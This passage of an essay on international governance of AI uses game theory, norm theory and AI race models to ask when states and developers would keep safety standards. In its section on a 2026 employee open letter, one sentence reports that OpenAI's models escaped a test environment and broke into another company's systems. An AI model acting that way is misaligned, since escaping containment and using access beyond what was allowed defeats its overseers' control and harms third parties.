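The top of the fraction is what a party gains immediately by breaking the standard, and the bottom is how much its payoff drops when the rival stops being cautious. With these payoffs, the condition is *δ* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one-half. If *δ* = 0.7, keeping the standard is worth 10 points and breaking it is worth about 8.7, so two selfish parties can both be cautious without a government forcing them to.

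Punishment can also be temporary. Under tit-for-tat, a party starts out cautious and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. A party that cheats once and then returns to the standard gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3. Cheating brings no gain if 3 + 3*δ* is at least 4 + *δ*, which again requires a *δ* of at least one-half. This milder rule lets the parties recover from a breach, though a false alarm can still set off repeated retaliation.

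Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race in every round, racing is still the best response, however patient they are. This is one reason Keohane thinks regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Once a regime exists, officials know each other and share information, and members may prefer keeping imperfect rules to starting again. An AI standard agreed while relations were good might therefore survive for a time after they worsened.

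### What monitoring buys

The calculation so far assumes that a party discovers a breach after one round. If it takes *L* rounds, the cheat collects *T* in each of them before the payoff falls to *P*. The condition becomes

*δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With a three-round lag in detection, *δ* must be at least about 0.79. A party with a *δ* of 0.7 would get about 11 points by cheating and 10 by keeping the standard, so an agreement that worked with prompt detection fails when detection is this slow.

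| Rounds before the rival reacts | Lowest *δ* at which the standard can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In each row, cooperation requires that a point at the time the rival reacts be worth at least half a point today. If inspectors need a year to uncover a secret training run, each party must value next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's. Most governments probably do on tariffs, but a developer that expects the race to end within the year may not. Better monitoring lets less patient parties cooperate because the rival can react sooner.

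*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) includes a similar lag in its model of two states. If each state could detect and answer a breach instantly, neither would gain by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem. Delay in responding matters as much as delay in detection, so prompt reports from an inspectorate achieve little if governments then argue for six months before acting.

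### When the argument fails

The calculation depends on the threat of retaliation, which disappears if cheating wins a permanent lead that the rival can do nothing about. Suppose such a lead is worth 5 points a round and keeping the standard is worth 3. Both streams of points continue indefinitely, so *δ* does not affect which is larger, and a patient party will cheat as readily as an impatient one. Either might still hold back if winning were dangerous. If winning carried a chance *d* of a disaster that left the winner with nothing, the lead would be worth an average of 5(1 − *d*) points a round, which is less than 3 once *d* is above 40%.

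A state that cheats on tariffs or exchange rates rarely gains a lasting advantage over the others. Keohane notes that force had little use among the countries he studied, which helped ensure that sudden violence would not end their dealings. Institutionalist theory is therefore strongest for AI rules whose violation brings a temporary commercial advantage, and weakest for a race to superintelligence, if the winner really could disarm everyone else.

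Secrecy can be just as damaging. As the detection lag *L* grows, *δ*^*L* shrinks towards zero, so even a very patient party will gain from a breach that stays hidden long enough. Reputation doesn't prevent this either, because others can't think worse of a government for a breach they don't know about. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model create such a lag when they run new AI models internally before announcing them.

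Retaliation works less well in large groups. If one of fifty countries shelters a careless developer, the harm to each of the others may be too small to justify retaliating, even if the total harm is great. A country that retaliated by going back to racing would also punish the 48 others that kept the rule. Snidal showed that a larger group can ease worries about relative gains, but it can also make punishment less likely. An institution can help by aiming a penalty, such as the loss of market access, at the offender alone, though some member must still accept the losses that come with imposing it.

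Keohane quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin's judgement that nearly all nations meet nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time. But governments choose which obligations to accept. Fearon cites George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued that states make agreements only as demanding as they expect to be able to enforce. A high rate of compliance may therefore show that the treaties required little, and it gives no assurance that states would keep a strict limit on frontier AI.

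### Patience also makes for hard bargaining

Fearon found that a long future, which institutionalists had treated as good for cooperation, can also delay agreement. He argues that nearly every negotiation involves both disputes over which rule to adopt and problems of cheating, which Krasner had contrasted. States must settle on a version of the agreement before they can enforce it, and the prospect of enforcement affects how hard they bargain.

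In his model, two states each prefer a different one of two possible deals. They hold out until one gives way, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. The chosen deal then sets the payoff for mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A patient state holds out longer because many years of better terms matter more to it than another month of waiting.

In one of Fearon's examples, winning the dispute is worth 20% more than accepting the other side's deal, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium (a stable pair of strategies), they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate to 5% makes the states better able to keep an agreement, but by the same formula it lowers their chance of reaching one within a year to about 39%.

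Fearon acknowledges that his result is limited because he allows only two possible deals. When negotiators can split the difference in many ways, it is unclear in theory whether they will settle at once or still hold out to show that they can bear the delay. In AI, negotiators could easily choose a computing threshold between two proposals, but it is harder to imagine a compromise over whether foreign inspectors may enter a laboratory at all.

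The longer a government expects the AI race to last, therefore, the more reason it has to keep an agreement, but also to fight over its terms. A government that expects a decisive breakthrough in three years has less time to profit from better terms and more reason to cheat. Renegotiating a standard every two years might ease the deadlock over terms by lowering the stakes of each bargain. It would do little to deter a government that could gain a decisive advantage by cheating between renewals.

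Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements between equally strong states are harder to enforce, because the disadvantaged side has more to gain by cheating. Weaker states will accept worse terms if having no agreement hurts them more. Countries without frontier developers might therefore comply with an AI standard written mainly for others, while China or the United States would be less likely to.

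Fearon predicts that states won't bargain seriously when they expect cheating to undo any agreement. They may instead talk about how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Evidence from diplomacy may therefore understate the fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little of it at the 1978 Bonn economic summit, but it may have kept other subjects from ever reaching a summit. Vague declarations on AI are consistent with Fearon's prediction, though governments also issue them when they are only beginning to understand a problem.

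### Which standards need policing

The word "standard" covers rules with very different requirements. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2001) sorts international standards by two distinctions. The first is between cases structured like a prisoner's dilemma, in which one party's conduct leaves others worse off, and coordination cases, in which a rule becomes more useful as more parties adopt it. The second is between effects that arise physically or through technology and effects that arise when governments make policy.

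Examples from AI can fill all four of their categories:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects through technology** | Limits on releasing models that could cause damage abroad | A common format for incident reports |
| **Effects through public policy** | An agreement not to attract AI companies with lax rules | Licensing rules that let one country recognise another's safety certificates |

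The repeated-game argument applies to the rules in the left-hand column. Those in the right-hand column are mostly self-enforcing, but monitoring can still be useful, because a country that recognises foreign certificates needs to know that the tests took place. Agreeing on a common form for reporting accidents solves the coordination problem but does not remove the temptation to conceal, so a company may gladly use the form and still leave out its worst accident.

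### Institutional designs for AI

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that closely follows this logic. It would certify jurisdictions whose regulation of civilian AI met an international standard. Member states could refuse imports containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling specialised chips to them. Governments would still regulate their own companies, so the organisation would not have to police every laboratory itself.

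The proposal links safety to trade, much as Keohane's example links nuts and bolts to semiconductors. A prompt loss of market access could work like a domestic fine, making it better to match a rival's caution even if the two never dealt with each other again. But the largest markets and the leading developers are in the same few countries. The countries imposing the penalty would lose little by excluding a small state but would hurt themselves by excluding the United States or China. A scheme for civilian AI would also leave out military projects, which worry realists most.

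Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten put more weight on inspection in their 2025 proposal for a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers that train models above a computing threshold would face strict oversight, with audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The audits would shorten the detection lag, and a timely pause could stop a project before it got close to a decisive prize.

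The treaty's pause depends on danger, but it would also need the kind of restraint found in the repeated game, which depends on what the rival does. A government that had halted its own developers would want to know that its rival had stopped too, and would probably let them restart if it hadn't. McBride and Thierer doubt that competing states would allow the necessary access to models and code. If they are right, violations would still take a long time to detect, and the treaty would be much less effective.

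Under either proposal, a party sure of escaping detection and punishment would still get 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. Its caution depends on what others do and can see, so the institution manages the conflict without resolving it. Keohane would hardly count this as an objection, since he defined cooperation as a response to conflict. He assumed selfish governments to answer realists on their own terms, but he called that assumption a simplification because governments include people who care about more than their country's advantage.

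## Can common norms change what developers and states want?

In Keohane's theory, institutions change a government's incentives but not its goals. Constructivists ask where those goals come from. If shared norms can change what a government or company wants, two rivals might one day keep an AI safety standard without inspectors or penalties, because their interests would no longer conflict.

### Why some missiles are frightening

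Alexander Wendt made the best-known case for the view that common norms can change what states want in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He accepted that states have no government above them, but denied that this alone makes them fear each other. The United States feared Soviet missiles but not British ones, because it had learned to expect different behavior from the two countries.

Wendt imagined two parties who meet with no shared history. One makes a gesture, and the other guesses what it means and responds. If the early exchanges look threatening, each side arms and takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, until both think of themselves as rivals. After a friendlier start, each might come to see the other's safety as part of its own interests.

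On this account, the number *k* in Grieco's formula, which measures how much a state minds its rival's gains, is a product of history. A state might even welcome those gains. Suppose each party in the prisoner's dilemma adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of the other's. If the rival is cautious, caution is worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 4 + *w*. If the rival races, caution is worth 1 + 4*w* and racing is worth 2 + 2*w*. In both cases caution is better once *w* is above one-half, so two parties who each valued the other's gains more than half as much as their own would both be cautious, even without monitoring.

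Close allies may sometimes come near this, but the United States and China are far from it. Wendt conceded that a competitive system tends to perpetuate itself. His main example of a way out was Mikhail Gorbachev, who made one-sided concessions, treating the West as a partner and inviting it to behave like one. Mearsheimer objected that constructivists end up explaining these changes by material causes such as Soviet economic decline. Even if Wendt is right that hostility can fade, a government that wants an AI agreement still needs to know how to make it fade.

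### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify themselves. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a growing norm against them.

A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who try to persuade others that a practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross, which campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. If such people win over enough states, a "cascade" may follow, in which other governments adopt the norm with little pressure at home. They want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

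Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on landmines spread faster. Sixty countries supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

A shared norm would resolve a conflict over AI safety only if the parties internalised it, so that they no longer wanted to break it. During a norm cascade, a government may still want to break the norm but comply for fear of disgrace. In the prisoner's dilemma, disgrace that lowers a racing party's payoff by more than one point works like a fine, so it manages the conflict for as long as others keep disapproving.

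In both examples the cascade began when about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink treat that figure as tentative and admit that nobody has explained why tipping points occur. They also say that some states matter more than others, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join, and it could still protect people wherever governments observed it. By contrast, a hundred governments with no frontier developer could adopt a norm against reckless AI development, giving up almost nothing, and the norm would still fail if the United States or China ignored it.

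The content of a norm may also affect its chances of adoption. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the chain from cause to harm is short. Antislavery and suffrage campaigners succeeded, while a temperance movement that included many of the same people did not. The chain from a large training run to a catastrophe is long and disputed. Campaigners against AI systems that help people make biological weapons have an easier case to explain.

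### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders feared retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence cannot fully explain this, because the United States also did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. She compared the bombing of Japan with later US decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

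In Tannenwald's account, leaders at first resented the nuclear taboo as a constraint. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo, which stood in the way of using atomic weapons in Korea. By the Gulf War, American leaders hardly treated a nuclear strike as a real option, and many thought a civilised country would not carry one out. If she is right, the norm at first restrained leaders who were tempted to use nuclear weapons, and later largely removed the temptation.

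Defenders of the deterrence explanation can point to other reasons for restraint in each case. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union or China would widen the war. Korea also had few suitable targets, and commanders wanted to save a limited stockpile for Europe. In the Gulf, conventional weapons were enough. T. V. Paul, another scholar of non-use, gave more weight to reputation and the fear of setting a precedent, and preferred to call non-use a "tradition" that leaders might abandon under pressure.

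Survey evidence also suggests that the public has not fully internalised the taboo. In an experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans became much more willing to support a nuclear strike when it had a clear military advantage over a conventional one. This does not refute Tannenwald's evidence about leaders, because voters don't make these decisions, but it makes it harder to believe that the norm would survive a war in which nuclear weapons offered a decisive advantage.

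The taboo against using nuclear weapons gives some hope for a rule against using AI in some especially destructive way. It gives less hope for a rule against racing to build AI, because the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo was growing. The taboo also had a clear line, since everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, while no equally visible line separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

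### Experts who share a diagnosis

Norms can also enter government through specialists. In 1992 Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of testing evidence, and a policy aim. When a problem is so complicated that governments are unsure of their own interests, they turn to these experts. The experts can then influence how a government defines its interests, especially if they obtain permanent posts.

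Haas's main example was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. Finnemore and Sikkink write that the ecologists succeeded partly by persuading governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded colleagues. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom judged the effort much more harshly in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They write that governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution kept increasing.

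The two accounts are compatible. Ecologists may have changed who worked on the problem and how officials described it without changing what governments would pay to solve it. An AI safety institute staffed by worried scientists could have the same limited effect.

### Why do states keep their agreements?

The dispute over the Mediterranean was part of a larger debate about why states comply with agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states keep most of their agreements, and that punishment has little to do with it. States sign treaties that suit their interests, feel obliged to follow them, and save effort by not constantly reconsidering them. When they fail to comply, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill, or circumstances have changed. The Chayeses concluded that sanctions are costly and mostly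 don't address these causes, and that clearer rules, technical help, open reporting and patient discussion work better.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They compare the reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, so treaties should be judged by their "depth", meaning how far they move states from what they would have done anyway.

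The more a treaty requires of states, the more enforcement it needs, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation. In one numerical example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but a similar limit would apply to AI. Companies might keep a promise to publish safety reports even with no penalty for breaking it, but break a promise to delay their best model for a year.

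Arms control fits their argument fairly well. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, would have let each superpower's total nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Later treaties made real cuts without strong penalties, but the Soviet Union was weakening and then collapsing at the time, so it is unclear how much the treaties themselves changed. In trade, governments made retaliation harder to block when they moved from GATT to the more demanding rules of the World Trade Organization.

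Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships went far over the limits. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes say this happened because the new rule was easier to monitor. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Inspectors needed both tanks they could see and the power to detain ships. An AI standard that required particular security equipment in a data centre would be easier to police than one that told engineers how to behave.

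Following one rule as it becomes stricter is a better way to test the two schools than a compliance rate, which cannot decide between them on its own. If Chayes and Chayes are right, states will comply with the stricter rule without stronger penalties, provided it is clear and they are able to follow it. If Downs and his co-authors are right, either penalties or breaches will increase as the rule becomes stricter. It also helps to look at which states break a rule and why. Cases in which poor countries comply once they receive help support the first view. Japan's systematic and often secret breaches of the naval limits agreed in Washington in the 1920s support the second, since neither confusion nor poverty explains them.

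The critics call the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shallow because most of the cuts came before states ratified it. A constructivist could answer that scientific evidence and public concern had already changed what governments and manufacturers wanted. What states "would have done anyway" may therefore be the result of a norm. Downs and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they complain that policymakers know little about how to bring such changes about.

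### What the AI employees' letter shows

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

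The letter is poor evidence that interests have changed. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is a fair description of a prisoner's dilemma. They would have less need to call for new tools to contain that pressure if they thought it had gone. In a comment printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI added that companies and countries still have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity does not.

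There is better evidence that beliefs have changed, at least about speed. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace had been a shock. But many signatories may have held the same fears for years, and the letter does not record what they thought before. They also don't all agree now. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises the wording for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. That wording makes signatures easier to collect, but also makes them weaker evidence of what the signatories believe.

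The letter belongs to the emergence stage of the norm life cycle. Its signatories resemble norm entrepreneurs, with the unusual advantage that some of them run the laboratories they want to restrain. They also belong to a profession, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that professions can internalise norms through training, as doctors learn to put life first. If AI researchers came to regard unsafe haste as malpractice, a company would find it hard to race without them. Signing a letter is far easier than refusing to work on a model or resigning, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many would go that far.

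### Scientists across rival states

The letter came mostly from employees of American companies. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists. Their founders were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, which kept scientists from the two Cold War blocs talking about nuclear weapons.

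The fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. In its declaration, described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called on states to coordinate against this threat and the misuse of AI in biology. They also mentioned the possible loss of control over AI systems as a broader future challenge.

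These scientists look like the beginnings of an epistemic community, and some of them hold the kind of official posts that Haas thought important. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, and quotes his warnings about deceptive models and existential risk. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for hopeful signs. Holding a post at an institute does not give a scientist power over training runs.

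Agreement among experts has not yet led governments to agree. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy said in 2026 that experts were already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle was political. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports on a consultation with more than 1,500 written submissions, in which most groups ranked safety first and only governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first.

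### Could changed beliefs be enough?

A state or company can change its behaviour without changing its goals. In the RAND model described earlier, a country that raises its estimate of the danger enough no longer wants to accelerate when its rival is careful, though it values being first as much as before. If both countries raise their estimates this much, they are in a stag hunt, and joint caution resolves the conflict even if neither cares about the other's welfare.

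Each must also know that the other has changed its mind. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the letter helps to create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Caution in a stag hunt depends on trusting the rival to be cautious too, and rivals can build that trust by stating their worries publicly rather than keeping them private. The letter may have built such trust among American companies, but Washington cannot learn from it what Beijing believes, and the dialogues show only what some Chinese scientists think.

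A stronger belief in danger can also make a race worse. Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it builds superintelligence first, and at 30% if a less careful rival does. Winning then reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. If new evidence doubles both estimates, winning reduces it by 40 points, and the developer has more reason to hurry unless it can get the rival to stop too. Amodei signed the letter, but shortly before it appeared he had warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, as Willison (2026) recounts. The two positions are consistent, but someone who holds both would need an agreement that covered China.

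It therefore matters which danger people come to believe in. Governments that fear terrorists with AI-designed weapons have a reason to share warnings and protect their models, but they can still race each other. Fear of losing control of AI makes winning the race less attractive, provided each government thinks its own project could fail in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the assessment of that risk. If American and Chinese researchers could each reproduce the same loss of control in their own laboratories, neither government would have to rely on the other's claims about the danger.

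## What do models of an AI race say about safety standards?

Rivals who agree that AI is dangerous may still accept a good deal of danger to win the race. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since at least 2013. The models leave out most of what happens in laboratories and governments, but researchers can add a safety standard to a modeled race and work out which rivals would follow it.

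### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

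A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the stronger is ahead by Δ (delta). If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker can beat it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the weaker team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The weaker team therefore holds back if

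*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The stronger team chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win. That level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The race is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close in capability and their enmity is high.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which always lowers the risk. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

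| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. An exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more developers also shifts its resources towards speed.

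Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for the many safety standards that require developers to disclose what their AI models can do.

### Adding a safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race to the bottom, but their model doesn't include any. The following illustration adds one. Two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, each knows the other's capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). A shared standard requires a safety level of at least 0.7. If the teams' scores are tied, the more capable team wins.

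| | Stronger team's safety | Weaker team's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No standard** | 0.2 | 0 | Stronger | 80% |
| **Both keep the floor** | 0.9 | 0.7 | Stronger | 10% |
| **Only the stronger keeps the floor** | 0.7 | Just under 0.5 | Weaker | Just over 50% |

Without a standard, the weaker team loses nothing by dropping all precautions, so it does and scores 0.8. The stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to match that score. A common safety floor limits the weaker team to a score of 0.1, and because its rival has been slowed, the stronger team can win with a safety level of 0.9, well above the floor.

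If only the stronger team keeps to the safety floor, its best score is 0.3, and the weaker team wins with a safety level just under 0.5. This is still less dangerous than having no standard. But the stronger team gets nothing if it loses, so once it expects the weaker team to break the floor, it will return to a safety level of 0.2, and the risk will go back up to 80%.

The weaker team has an even stronger incentive to breach the floor secretly. While the stronger team is still at a safety level of 0.9, the weaker team can win by going just below the floor of 0.7, which raises its expected payoff from 0 to almost 0.7.

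Lower enmity doesn't remove this problem. A floor *f* lets the stronger team win at *f* + Δ instead of Δ/*e*, so it improves safety only if *f* + Δ is greater than Δ/*e*. The weaker team gets (1 − *e*)(*f* + Δ) by keeping the floor and almost *f* by secretly breaching it. Breaching pays if

*f* > (1 − *e*)(*f* + Δ), which rearranges to *f* + Δ > Δ/*e*.

In this model, a minimum safety standard makes the race safer exactly when it is high enough to give the weaker team a reason to cheat, so it can manage the conflict between the teams but not resolve it.

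A payment from the stronger team might keep the weaker team from cheating. The floor increases the stronger team's payoff by *f* + Δ − Δ/*e*, and the weaker team's gain from cheating is *e* times that amount. The stronger team's gain is therefore always large enough to cover the payment, if a payment is worth the same to both. With *e* = 1, the stronger team would have to give up nearly all of its 0.7 gain. With *e* = 0.5, it gains 0.5 from the floor and would need to pay only 0.25. But the payment has to come after the race, when there may be no one who can make the winner pay.

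*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could avoid the delay. The leading country shares some of its discoveries with the country behind it, which in return gives up work on a particular type of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

Companies could also promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI, an idea known as a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a clause, starting from the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the losers get part of the prize, losing is less bad for them, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the illustration, cutting *e* from 1 to 0.5 would raise the winner's safety from 0.2 to 0.4 without any floor.

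### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

The team with the higher score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so all states are more careful.

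Luck also changes the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities leads close rivals to take more risks, but it lets states that are far apart in capability take fewer. In one set of simulations with strong enmity, public information makes the race safer than private information does when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when *m* is above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. But the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance explains only the start of the build-up. The case is also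 more about how many missiles to build than about how carefully to develop a new technology.

Their account of the atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed and success looked more certain, the work became secret and spending rose sharply. If AI follows the same pattern, states will find it easier to agree on a standard while they are still unsure which research will succeed.

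### From racing to cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies more willing to be careful together. They were affiliated with OpenAI at the time. They identify five factors, and four of these correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier:

| Factor | Payoff it changes |
|---|---|
| Large shared gains from cooperation | Raises the 3 each party gets when both are cautious |
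| Little exposure if the other side does not cooperate | Raises the 1 for being cautious alone |
| Little advantage from exploiting the other side | Lowers the 4 for racing alone |
| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | Lowers the 2 each party gets when both race |

The remaining factor is trust, which matters most once the payoffs have become those of a stag hunt. Fear of a shared disaster is not enough to produce those payoffs. If the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 0, a party does better to be cautious if its rival races (1 rather than 0), but still does better to race if its rival is cautious (4 rather than 3). Each side may then keep racing in the hope that the other will give way.

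Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on research, open their work to oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards. They argue that drug companies, which have good reason to hurry, do not abandon safety because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. On this account, a shared minimum standard works in pharmaceuticals because pressure from outside the race maintains it.

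Han and co-authors have studied whether pledges could do this for AI. In their basic model, teams develop AI over many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a team that has skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a version for many teams, others may also discover that a team is unsafe, and its products then earn nothing in that round.

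Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let two teams promise each other to be safe before they start. In their main examples, an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the chance of disaster is 50%, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
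| **Team is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, which at this speed exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams tend to choose safety without any rule. Below it, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues treat a penalty on all risk-taking as over-regulation.

One model simulates 100 teams that copy whichever strategies earn the most. At the lower end of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to make the pledge, keep it with anyone else who makes it, punish those who break it, and race against those who refuse to make it. Refusing brings little advantage because the other side will race too. When the risk is low, teams can decline the pledge and take risks without being punished. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes those who break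 the pledge.

Weak enforcement is less successful. Some teams make false pledges if punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater. The study mainly compares penalties with and without a prior pledge, so it does not directly test pledges that carry no penalty. Teams still have an incentive to break a pledge under the model's payoffs, because a team that breaks its pledge to a safe partner gets 76.2, while one that keeps it gets 51.

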